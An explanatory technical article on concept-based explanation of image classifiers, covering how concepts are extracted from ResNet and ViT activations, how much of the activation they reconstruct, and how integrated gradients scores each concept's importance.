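# Concept importance and concept reconstruction in vision models

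## Background: activations, concepts and attribution

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI that describes what happens inside an image classifier in terms of visual features a person could name, such as striped fur, the blade of a saw, or hands lifting a barbell. Researchers start with the classifier's activations, the numbers it computes between the input pixels and the class label. They rewrite these activations as a mixture of a few learned patterns, called concepts, and measure how much each concept contributes to the label. Some researchers also test the concepts by trying to predict, from a model's activations, how strongly each concept is present in an image.

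### Cutting a classifier in two

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and outputs one score per class. A neural network computes f in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input, so one can cut the network after any layer. Call everything below the cut h and everything above it g. Then f(x) = g(h(x)), or f = g∘h for short. The output of the lower part, a = h(x), is the activation, a vector of p numbers, and the upper part g is the head. (Authors differ over the letters, and some swap h and g.)

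The raw class scores that come out of the head are the logits, one number z_c for each class c. They can be negative and have no fixed sum. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If the second logit falls from 3 to 1, the probability of the first class rises to about 0.96, although its own logit is still 5. An explanation of a logit can therefore differ from an explanation of a probability for the same image.

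The network is often cut at the penultimate layer, the last one before the linear classifier. The head is then a single linear map, z_c = w_c · a + b_c, with one weight vector w_c and one constant b_c per class, and all the nonlinear computation is in h. Cutting at an earlier layer leaves nonlinear layers in the head, which makes it harder to determine what any part of the activation contributes to z_c.

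Where the network is cut also affects which concepts can be found. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic tool to label single neurons (single entries of the activation vector) with English words in four vision transformers of twelve layers each. Colour words were the main category in the first layer, where nineteen neurons of one model were all labelled "green". By the last layer, colour words were almost absent, and words for objects, animals and plants dominated. The labels are rough, and the researchers kept only neurons whose label fitted better than the layer's average, fewer than half of the 768 in each layer. Still, the shift from colours to objects appeared in all four models, so a cut near the head is probably better for finding a concept such as "hands lifting a barbell".

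### Two kinds of network

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a convolutional network. Each layer slides small filters over a grid and computes one number per filter at every position. In later layers the grid shrinks and the number of filters, or channels, grows, so a 224 × 224 pixel image ends up as a 7 × 7 grid with 512 channels in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. Each block of layers ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so every entry of the final grid is zero or positive. Global average pooling then takes the mean of each channel over the 49 positions. This gives one vector of 512 or 2,048 numbers, which a linear layer maps to 1,000 logits, one for each class of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Averaging discards position, so a channel that responds to stripes has much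 the same mean whether the stripes are at the top left or the bottom right.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, or ViT, which first cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the "Base" model, 1,024 in the "Large" one), and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It then puts an extra vector, the class token, in front of the patch vectors. In every layer, including the first, self-attention mixes information between all these vectors, and so across the whole image. A small two-layer network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, only the class token goes into the head. It first passes through a layer normalisation, which among other things subtracts the vector's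 own mean, and no ReLU follows, so the activation has negative as well as positive entries.

The difference in sign affects comparisons between the two families. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) take the pooled vector from ResNets and the class token from ViTs. Their extraction method for ResNets permits only non-negative concept vectors, while their method for ViTs permits signed ones. A gap between the families in their results could come partly from that choice. They also feed the models crops instead of whole photographs. They take sixteen crops of 64 × 64 pixels from each image and enlarge them to the full input size, so each crop has its own activation. These crops are unrelated to the 16 × 16 patches inside a ViT.

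### What a heatmap leaves out

Feature attribution is the older way to explain a single prediction. An attribution method assigns each pixel of an image a value for its contribution to one class score, and the values are usually shown as a heatmap over the image. The simplest version, saliency, uses the gradient ∂z_c/∂x_ij, the rate at which the logit of class c changes with the pixel at position (i, j). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which accumulates such gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. Other methods perturb parts of the image and record how the output changes.

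All of these methods show where the evidence for a prediction is in the image, but not what it is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, which the model classifies correctly. The heatmap marks the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. A viewer cannot tell whether the colour or the shape of those parts mattered, or how much they mattered compared with the plumage. The heatmaps in the paper's bird examples also almost always mark the head or upper body, whatever the species, so they do little to explain why the model predicted one species and not another.

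In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a ResNet-50 that classifies a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The heatmap does not explain the mistake. Their concept analysis finds two patterns behind the output, which they name "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are plausible for the class, since people who clear snow from a driveway often wear ski trousers. Fel and colleagues write that heatmaps "show where the model looks but not what it sees".

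Some experimental evidence supports the complaint. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate how much each one relied on the picture and on the caption. They then showed 50 people heatmaps from two attribution methods and asked how important the picture and caption were to the model. People answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment used only one artificial task, and it shows that people misread heatmaps, which is a different problem from heatmaps that show the computation inaccurately.

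One benchmark measures how well people can predict a model's output after studying explanations of the model. CRAFT, a concept-based method, significantly improved their predictions in two of three scenarios, so using concepts does not guarantee a more useful explanation.

### Concepts as directions

An activation of p numbers is a point in a p-dimensional space. Kim and colleagues proposed that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. To find the direction for "striped", they collected the activations of striped images and of random images, fitted a flat boundary between the two groups, and took the vector perpendicular to it. Moving an activation along this vector should have the same kind of effect as adding stripes to the image.

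A given direction may not mean anything to a person. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, concede that a concept is not easy to define precisely, and set out desirable properties instead. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, and should resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts. The concept should also be necessary for predicting the class correctly. When an algorithm finds the directions, people name them afterwards by looking at the crops in which each concept is strongest, as they did with "dirt" in the astronaut example. The concepts may also differ from the ones a person would pick. For the class "basketball", Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training images of the class that they inspected, 48 contained a jersey.

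With several concepts at once, some notation is needed. Let v_1, …, v_k be the concept vectors, each as long as the activation, and stack them as the rows of a matrix V, the dictionary. The activation of one image is then approximately a weighted sum of concepts:

a ≈ u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + … + u_kv_k = uV

The concept coefficient u_i is the strength of concept i in that image. The residual, a − uV, is the part of the activation that the sum leaves out. For many images, the activations are stacked as the rows of a matrix A, and dictionary learning algorithms look for a U and a V such that A ≈ UV. The number of concepts is usually small, so we should expect a residual. Kondapaneni and colleagues, for example, use ten concepts per class, while the activation of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 entries.

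A concept can have a large coefficient but little importance, because the coefficient measures how strongly the concept is present and importance measures its effect on a class score. For example, sky may fill half of every blue jay photograph and so have a large coefficient, but removing it might barely change the blue jay logit. At the penultimate layer, if v_i is orthogonal to the class weights w_c, concept i adds nothing to the logit of class c, however large u_i is.

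TCAV (Kim et al.) required people to choose the concepts and supply example images for each. Ghorbani et al. automated the search for concepts in 2019 with ACE, and CRAFT later expressed each activation as a sum of several concepts. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) then showed that the existing methods share two steps, extracting concepts and scoring their importance, and that the second step can be treated as attribution with concepts in place of pixels. RSVC (Kondapaneni et al., 2025) builds on both steps to compare the concepts of two models.

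### Two meanings of reconstruction

"Reconstruction" can mean two different things here, which a toy example helps to distinguish. In this example, activations have three entries and the dictionary has two concepts, fur with v_1 = (2, 0, 1) and grass with v_2 = (0, 1, 1). For an image with activation a = (4.2, 1.4, 2.6), the least-squares coefficients are u = (2, 1).

Activation reconstruction approximates the activation from its concept coefficients. With coefficients of 2 for fur and 1 for grass, the reconstruction is uV = (4, 1, 3). The residual is (0.2, 0.4, −0.4). Its length is 0.6 and the activation's is 5.1, so the error is about 12%.

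Concept reconstruction goes from the activation to an estimate of the coefficients, by means of a regression that somebody has fitted on other images. Suppose the fitted rule for fur is "half the first entry of a". On four images it might do this:

| Image | First entry of a | True fur coefficient | Predicted fur coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
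| 4 | 5.4 | 3 | 2.7 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.99, so fur is easy to recover. Kondapaneni and colleagues score every concept with this kind of correlation. They call the score same-model concept similarity (SMCS) when the activations come from the concept's own model, and cross-model concept similarity (CMCS) when they come from a different model.

In the same-model task, the regression predicts coefficients from the same activations used to compute them. This is nearly trivial in the toy example, where the formula (4a_1 − a_2 + a_3)/9 gives the exact least-squares fur coefficient for any activation. It is harder in practice because Kondapaneni and colleagues require coefficients to be non-negative, and the formula fails wherever that constraint changes the solution. Their regression also has a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero, so it can use only a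 few entries of the activation, much as the rule in the table uses one.

Success at one kind of reconstruction does not imply success at the other. If a large vector orthogonal to both concept vectors is added to a, the rebuilt activation matches the new a poorly, but the least-squares coefficients and their formula do not change. A dictionary may also rebuild one model's activations almost perfectly while a second model's activations contain no information about one of the dictionary's concepts.

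For any model, we can then ask which concepts drive its output and whether those concepts are easy or hard to recover from activations. A low cross-model score for an important concept may mean that the other model lacks the feature, but a low same-model score can't be explained this way, because the coefficients are a function of the model's own activations. The problem is then probably in the dictionary or the regression. Kondapaneni and colleagues report that in ResNets the more important concepts tend to be easier to recover from the model's own activations, whereas some ViTs have important concepts that are hard to recover.

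## How concepts are extracted, and how much of the activation they reproduce

### From photographs to concept vectors

Most extraction methods build a separate dictionary for each class. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues start with the images that the model assigns to the class, whatever their correct label. For "shovel", these can include photographs without a shovel, like the one of the astronaut on the Moon. Fel and colleagues chose this deliberately, because using only correctly classified images would leave out the model's mistakes.

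A whole photograph usually contains several concepts, so the next step is to cut it into patches. ACE uses a segmentation algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, by default takes 50 images per class and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. Because segments have irregular outlines and the network needs a full rectangular image, ACE fills the area around each segment with a constant value and enlarges the result to the input size. This filler can change the activation. CRAFT avoids the filler by using rectangular crops, which only need resizing. Many current networks were trained on resized crops, so these inputs should be fairly similar to their training images.

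Crops have a drawback too, since one crop can contain half a dog and some lawn. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, introduces HU-MCD, a method that goes back to segments but takes them from the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects. HU-MCD passes the outline through the layers together with the image and discards activations that depend only on the hidden area, so it needs no filler.

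The patches then go through the lower part of the network, h. Their activations, averaged over all positions if the network is convolutional, become the rows of the matrix A, which the algorithm factorises into U and V.

CRAFT requires every entry of U and V to be zero or positive. There is no known efficient method for finding the best such pair, but finding the best U for a fixed V is a convex problem, and so is finding the best V for a fixed U. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two until the error stops falling. This leads to a local minimum, which may not be the best solution overall.

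For a new image, the algorithm keeps V fixed and solves only for u. In the toy dictionary from the background section, fur = (2, 0, 1) and grass = (0, 1, 1). For a new activation a = (4, 0, 1), ordinary least squares gives coefficients of 1.89 for fur and −0.44 for grass. The negative coefficient is hard to interpret as an amount of grass in the image. The non-negativity constraint changes the coefficients to 1.8 and 0 and increases the length of the residual from 0.67 to 0.89.

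The last step is to look at the crops in which each concept is strongest. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues found crops that seemed to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If the top crops make no sense together, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer to produce sub-concepts. In a test, 73 volunteers tried to spot the one crop out of five that came from a different concept. Machine learning experts were right 70% of the time for concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, while laypeople were right 61% and 67% of the time. Only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant.

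### One problem, several constraints

In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues showed that the existing extraction methods all solve one problem:

minimise ‖A − UV‖²_F over U and V

The expression sums the squared residual entries over all crops. The methods differ in the constraint they place on U and V.

| Method | Constraint | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | ACE |
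| PCA or SVD | Concept vectors are orthogonal and have length 1 | A variant of ICE |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 | ICE, CRAFT |
| Semi-NMF | U ≥ 0, V may have any sign | Used for transformers |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes U from A, with few non-zero entries per row | TopK, JumpReLU |

(ICE is a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues that factorises the grid of activations before the averaging step.)

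K-means sorts the patches into clusters, and the concept vectors are the cluster centres. A patch with fur and grass has to go into one cluster, so the method can't express it as a mixture. It also can't express how strongly a concept is present, because the coefficient is always 1. The advantage is that the reconstruction is always the centre of a group of real activations, so it tends to lie close to something the network produces. ACE also discards segments that are unlike the rest of their cluster. In Ghorbani and colleagues' example, asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van and forms a tight cluster, whereas grass from a single photograph matches nothing and is better removed. CRAFT raises a concern about how much information is lost this way.

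Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most. By a classical theorem, no other dictionary of the same size reconstructs A with a smaller squared error. But a concept that is equally present in every patch of a class adds no variance, so PCA could miss a dog's head if every dog crop included one. PCA also allows coefficients and vectors of either sign, so the reconstruction may contain negative numbers, which a ReLU never outputs.

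NMF can only add concepts together, so one concept can't cancel part of another, and the concepts tend to be parts that add up to the whole. Unlike PCA, NMF does not require orthogonal vectors, so two concepts can share entries of the activation, as fur and grass share the third entry in the toy dictionary. Most patches have a few large coefficients. Fel and colleagues cite human studies that found NMF concepts easy to interpret.

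NMF cannot exactly reproduce the final activations of a vision transformer, because they include negative entries and a product of non-negative matrices has none. Semi-NMF drops the non-negativity constraint on V but keeps it on U, so the amount of each concept is still non-negative, but the concept vectors can partly cancel each other. For example, if v_1 = (2, 1) and v_2 = (−1, 1), one unit of each gives (1, 2), whose first entry is smaller than it would be with v_1 alone. Because of this cancellation, Semi-NMF loses some of the pressure towards separate parts.

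Sparse autoencoders replace the optimisation over U with a small network called the encoder. This is usually a linear map followed by a function that sets most outputs to zero, such as TopK, which keeps only the K largest. The decoder is the dictionary V. Researchers can train the encoder and decoder together in batches, so the method works on datasets too large for the older algorithms. The dictionary often has more concepts than the activation has dimensions, with thousands shared across all classes instead of ten or twenty for one class.

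### Accuracy, sparsity and stability

Fel and colleagues measured these trade-offs for PCA, NMF and K-means on three convolutional networks: EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They used ten ImageNet classes and 16,000 images for each class. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, so these were presumably crops. All activations came from the penultimate layer. The results for ResNet-50 were:

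| Method | Relative error (lower is better) | Share of zero coefficients | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The relative error compares the length of the residual with the length of the activation. Even with PCA, which is optimal on this measure, the residual is more than half as long as the activation. NMF leaves out about a third of the activation's squared length, the quantity used for explained variance.

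The paper's text defines sparsity as the share of non-zero coefficients, but the 0.95 for K-means in the second column must be the share of zeros, because K-means has exactly one non-zero coefficient per patch. That value would fit a dictionary of twenty concepts.

For the last column, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts several times from different subsets of 1,000 images, matched the concepts across runs as closely as possible, and compared the directions of their vectors. A low value means each run found nearly the same concepts. They call the measure "stability", although lower values are better. PCA does badly, so a researcher who ran it on another sample of the same class might explain the model with rather different concepts.

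NMF looks like a good compromise between error and stability. Its error is 0.03 higher than PCA's, but its instability is less than half as large. K-means is somewhat more stable than NMF, but its error is another 0.09 higher and it cannot represent an activation as a mixture of concepts. The pattern is the same in the other two networks, where NMF's error is 0.63 for EfficientNetV2 and 0.75 for MobileNetV2. The error therefore depends more on the network than on the choice between NMF and PCA.

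Two further measures support NMF less clearly. The first is the distance from each reconstruction to the nearest real activation, which on ResNet-50 is 0.29 for both NMF and K-means and 0.36 for PCA. The second compares the overall distribution of reconstructions with that of real activations. On ResNet-50, NMF and K-means tie at 0.21 and PCA does better at 0.17, although Fel and colleagues argue that K-means should do poorly here because it collapses all patches onto a few points.

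When the measurements were repeated at four depths of ResNet-50, the last block gave the best overall results. This supports the usual practice of extracting concepts near the end of the network. The comparison included no transformers, so the same may not hold for them.

### Sparse autoencoders on large vision models

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to transformers and much larger dictionaries in *Archetypal SAE*. They trained sparse autoencoders on five vision models, using all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. For DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, each of the 50 passes through the data covered over 250 million patch activations. Plain NMF can't handle these activations, so they compared the autoencoders with semi-NMF and with convex-NMF, which builds the concept vectors from the activations.

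The table gives their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts, of which about 200 are active at a time. R² is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. Stability here is the average cosine similarity between matched concepts from different runs, so higher is better and 1 is perfect.

| Method | R² (%) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5 | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 89.9 | 0.54 |
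| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.93 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5 | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3 | 0.93 |

The standard autoencoders explain far more variance than semi-NMF at the same sparsity. These numbers aren't comparable with those for ResNet-50 above, which come from small dictionaries for single classes and use a different error measure. But the autoencoders' concepts change a lot between runs, even when only the random seed differs. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in the next run, where the best match had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Fel and colleagues interpret an average near 0.5 as meaning that roughly half of the concepts survive and the other half are new, but the average would be the same if every concept had a mediocre match. Under either interpretation, this instability seriously weakens the claim that "the model uses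 these concepts".

Their remedy borrows from archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994. Every concept vector must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. This keeps the vectors inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the activations. In a standard autoencoder, concept vectors can point in any direction, including directions where the model never produces an activation, and their final directions depend partly on their starting values.

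With hundreds of millions of activations, it's not feasible to learn a weight for each of them. Fel and colleagues therefore first summarise the data with K-means as 32,000 cluster centres, stacked in a matrix C, and use

V = WC + Λ

where each row of W contains the weights for one concept. The matrix Λ is a small correction that lets the vectors leave the convex hull a little. This correction makes the method "relaxed", and it brings the reconstruction up to the level of the TopK autoencoder while stability stays at 0.93.

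Fel and colleagues also tested whether the method recovers known concepts. They fed a vision model collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether each kind of object got its own concept. The archetypal autoencoders detected the objects with 94% to 96% accuracy, compared with 76% to 84% for the other methods. One drawback is that the relaxed archetypal dictionary contains near-duplicates. Its two most similar concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK.

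An archetypal autoencoder trained on DINOv2 had about the same reconstruction error for all the vectors of an image except the class token, where the error was highest. A standard ViT classifies from the class token alone, so a low average error over all patches may hide a worse reconstruction of the part that determines the output.

### Why several dictionaries fit the same activations

The instability arises because a dictionary V can always be swapped for R⁻¹V without changing the reconstruction, since UV = (UR)(R⁻¹V) for any invertible k × k matrix R. Only the constraints can rule out the alternatives. In the toy example, 2 × fur + 1 × grass gives (4, 1, 3). So does 1 × fur + 1 × "fur on grass", where "fur on grass" is the sum of the two vectors, (2, 1, 2). Both descriptions have non-negative coefficients, so the constraint allows both. If some other image shows grass and no fur, the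 second dictionary would need a coefficient of −1 for fur, so the non-negativity constraint rules that dictionary out. If grass never appears without fur, the data don't favour either dictionary.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, put this problem in statistical terms. They treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations, possibly with some randomness, and ask when the activations determine the concepts up to relabelling. Often they don't. Suppose the activation takes only two values, u and v, each half of the time. There might be two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. Or concept a might occur three quarters of the time and produce u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept b always produces v. Both explanations predict the same data, so more data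 cannot distinguish them. Yet if we observe v, we know which concept is present under the first explanation, while a and b are equally likely under the second. Squires and Ravikumar prove general conditions under which the concepts are unique, and use them to recover several known results, including ones on dictionary learning. A method's constraints therefore amount to assumptions about how the network stores concepts, and we can trust the extracted concepts only as much as we trust those assumptions.

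Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare sparse autoencoders with concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-chosen concepts, such as hair colour, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Both have non-negative coefficients and a set of concept directions. The non-negative combinations of a set of directions form a cone, so one can test whether a human-chosen concept lies in the autoencoder's cone, and whether a few of the autoencoder's concepts are enough to build it. Rocchi and colleagues use this as a partial check. An autoencoder that can't rebuild any of the expected concepts is suspect, but it may well find other, unlabelled concepts. The check depends on the labels, which may be incomplete or may not correspond to anything in the network.

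### Accurate reconstruction does not mean importance

A concept, like the sky in the blue jay photographs, can be strongly present yet barely affect the class score. Extraction does not prevent this, because all of these methods choose concepts by how well they rebuild activations, not by their effect on the output. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues give the similar example of "grass" in a photograph of a St Bernard.

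The toy dictionary shows how much such a concept can still improve the reconstruction. In the earlier image with a = (4.2, 1.4, 2.6), the coefficients are 2 for fur and 1 for grass. Adding grass to the dictionary more than halves the error of the best reconstruction, from 29% to 12%. If the weight vector for "St Bernard" is (1, −0.5, 0.5), the logit without the constant is 4.8. Fur contributes 5.0 to this logit, the residual contributes −0.2, and grass contributes exactly 0.

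The opposite can also happen. With a weight vector of (1, 3, −2), the logit is 3.2. Fur contributes 0, grass 1.0 and the residual 2.2. The residual is only 12% as long as the activation but contributes more than two thirds of the logit. Even a perfect method for scoring fur and grass would leave most of this logit unexplained.

Some evidence suggests that real dictionaries can miss directions that matter for classification. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues compared the classifier's weight vector for each class with the concept closest to it in direction. With dictionaries of 32,000 concepts, the average alignment for TopK autoencoders was 0.29 on a ViT and 0.31 on a ResNet, where 1 would be a perfect match. The relaxed archetypal version reached 0.50 and 0.62, but with 512 concepts on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, it scored 0.12 and TopK scored 0.17. A low score doesn't prove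 that a dictionary has missed a class direction, since several concepts could combine to form it even if none matches it alone. Still, the low scores are a reason not to rely on reconstruction error.

Completeness scores address this by asking whether a set of concepts is sufficient for the model's predictions. Yeh and colleagues introduced the idea, along with ConceptSHAP, a method for dividing the score among the concepts. They predict the class from the concept scores alone and compare the accuracy with that of the full model, counting only accuracy above chance. If the model is right 80% of the time, guessing gives 10%, and the concepts alone give 59%, the completeness is 49/70, or 0.7. (This is unrelated to the completeness of an attribution method, which concerns whether the attributions add up to the output.)

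Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), by Vielhaben and colleagues, uses a different completeness score, which doesn't require measuring accuracy. In MCD, a concept can span several directions instead of one. The method divides the classifier's weight vector into the parts that lie within each concept's subspace and a remainder that no concept covers. The smaller the remainder, the more complete the concepts are. In the toy example, the plane spanned by fur and grass contains 93% of the first weight vector's squared length but only 4% of the second's. The score would therefore be low if most of the logit came from the residual, as in the second case. HU-MCD uses the same score, and Grobrügge and colleagues show an example with a completeness of 0.66. By this measure, the concepts cover about two thirds of the weight vector, which doesn't mean that they retain two thirds of the model's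 accuracy.

A complete set of concepts may still be of little use to people. Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 participants an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. Participants chose correctly 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD. People did worse with MCD than with ACE, even though MCD has a completeness score and ACE has none, apparently because many of MCD's concepts for a class looked alike. HU-MCD scores concepts the same way as MCD but gets them from object outlines, so the difference in accuracy between the two probably comes from how they find concepts.

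## Integrated gradients applied to concepts

Kondapaneni and colleagues score each concept's importance with integrated gradients. The method works for any numerical inputs to a differentiable function, so concept coefficients can take the place of pixels.

### Why the gradient alone can mislead

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and sums the products, so each product is that feature's contribution to the output. A network has no fixed coefficients, but its gradient plays a similar role, so the obvious attribution is the gradient times the input.

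Gradient times input fails when the output saturates, meaning that it stops changing with a feature. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input assigns x an importance of 0, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan looked for saturation in Inception, a 22-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet (*Gradients of Counterfactuals*, 2016). They scaled the pixel brightness of thirty random images from zero to its true value. The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, and for most at about a fifth of full brightness. A probability can't exceed 1, so some flattening is unavoidable, but the logits and the intermediate layers flattened too.

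Inception labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994, but the pixels with the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the prediction did not depend on the pixels that the gradient had highlighted.

### The path integral and its axioms

Integrated gradients use the gradient along the whole way from a baseline to the input. Let F be the model's score, x the input and x' the baseline. The attribution of feature i is

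IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

The model receives the baseline at α = 0, the input at α = 1, and a mixture of the two in between. The integral is the average gradient along the straight path from baseline to input, and the factor in front is the total change in the feature. For the flat function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the feature's change of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

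The scores always add up in this way. By the chain rule, the rate at which F changes with α is the sum over all features of (x_i − x'_i) ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x')

This property is completeness. It also holds for networks with ReLUs, whose gradient is undefined only at isolated kinks.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan tested integrated gradients by blacking out the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in 150 images. The class score fell further with integrated gradients than with plain gradients. But a partly blacked-out photograph is unlike the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. They could not find an experiment that would distinguish the effects of a poor attribution method from those of a misbehaving model or the altered images, so in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* they argued from properties that any attribution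 method should have.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that the function does not depend on gets a score of zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores |
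| Completeness | The scores add up to F(x) − F(x') |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values in the input and in the baseline get equal scores |

Plain gradients violate sensitivity (a), as the flat function shows. A path method integrates the gradient along some path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan cite Friedman's theorem, from the economics of cost sharing, that only path methods always satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. They then prove that the straight line is the only path that also guarantees symmetry.

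This uniqueness holds only among methods that use a single path. A method that averages over several paths can satisfy all the same axioms. One such method, Shapley–Shubik, switches the features on one at a time and averages over every possible order. Suppose the function is min(x_1, x_2), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x_1, because x_1 is the smaller number along the entire path. Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. If a head raises a class score only when two concepts are both present, the axioms don't determine how to divide the credit between them.

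### From pixels to concept coefficients

To score concepts, we replace F with the function that takes concept coefficients, rebuilds the activation and passes it through the head, G(u) = g(uV). The score of concept i is then

φ_i = (u_i − u'_i) ∫₀¹ ∂g((u' + α(u − u'))V)/∂u_i dα

Fel and colleagues derive this formula in *A Holistic Approach* as one of a family of concept attribution methods. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) had already combined integrated gradients with TCAV in *Best of both worlds*, so that a single method could explain both individual predictions and the model's overall behaviour.

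Increasing u_i moves the activation along v_i, so by the chain rule ∂G/∂u_i = v_i · ∇g, where ∇g is the gradient of the head with respect to the activation. A straight path in coefficients is also a straight path in activations. If m is the average of ∇g along that path and the baseline is zero, the score of concept i is u_i(v_i · m), while integrated gradients on the individual entries of the rebuilt activation â = uV would give â_j m_j for entry j. Both sets of scores have the same total, but concept scores divide it among concepts instead of neurons. A forum post, *Interpretability*, sketches a proof that integrated gradients is the only path method with this kind of consistency under a change of coordinates. However, a small dictionary is only a partial change of coordinates because it leaves a residual.

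The axioms apply to G, which weakens implementation invariance. Two networks can produce the same output for every image and still have different activations at the cut. They would then have different dictionaries and different concept scores, so the axiom holds only for the head.

Fel and colleagues, and Kondapaneni and colleagues after them, compute the scores roughly as follows:

1. Pass the image or crop through the lower part of the network to get a, and solve for u with the dictionary V fixed.
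2. Choose a class c and set all baseline coefficients to zero.
3. Take 30 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1. For each one, feed αuV into the head and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every coefficient.
4. Average the gradients with the trapezoidal rule, in which the first and last points count half.
5. Multiply the average gradient for concept i by u_i.
6. For a class-level score, average the results over the images or crops of the class.

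Kondapaneni and colleagues do not state their integration rule, but they base their code on Xplique, the library that Fel and colleagues also used.

Thirty steps is a choice, and the number needed depends on how curved the head is. Xplique's *IntegratedGradients* defaults to 50 steps and a baseline of 0. For whole networks, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends 20 to 300 steps for an error within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness makes the error simple to check, because the scores should add up to the change in output. *Integrated Gradients* in Captum, another software library, reports an approximation error computed this way.

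### With a linear head, the integral disappears

At the penultimate layer, the head is g(a) = w_c · a + b_c if the output is the logit. Substituting uV for a gives

G(u) = Σ_i u_i(v_i · w_c) + b_c

The gradient with respect to u_i is v_i · w_c everywhere, so the average along the path is the same number. With a zero baseline, the score is therefore exactly

φ_i = u_i(v_i · w_c)

When the logit is linear in the concept coefficients, integrated gradients with a zero baseline scores each concept as its coefficient times the dot product of the concept vector and the class weights. Gradient times input gives the same score, and so does removing the concept and measuring the drop in the logit. Integrating along a path corrects for saturation, which a linear function doesn't have.

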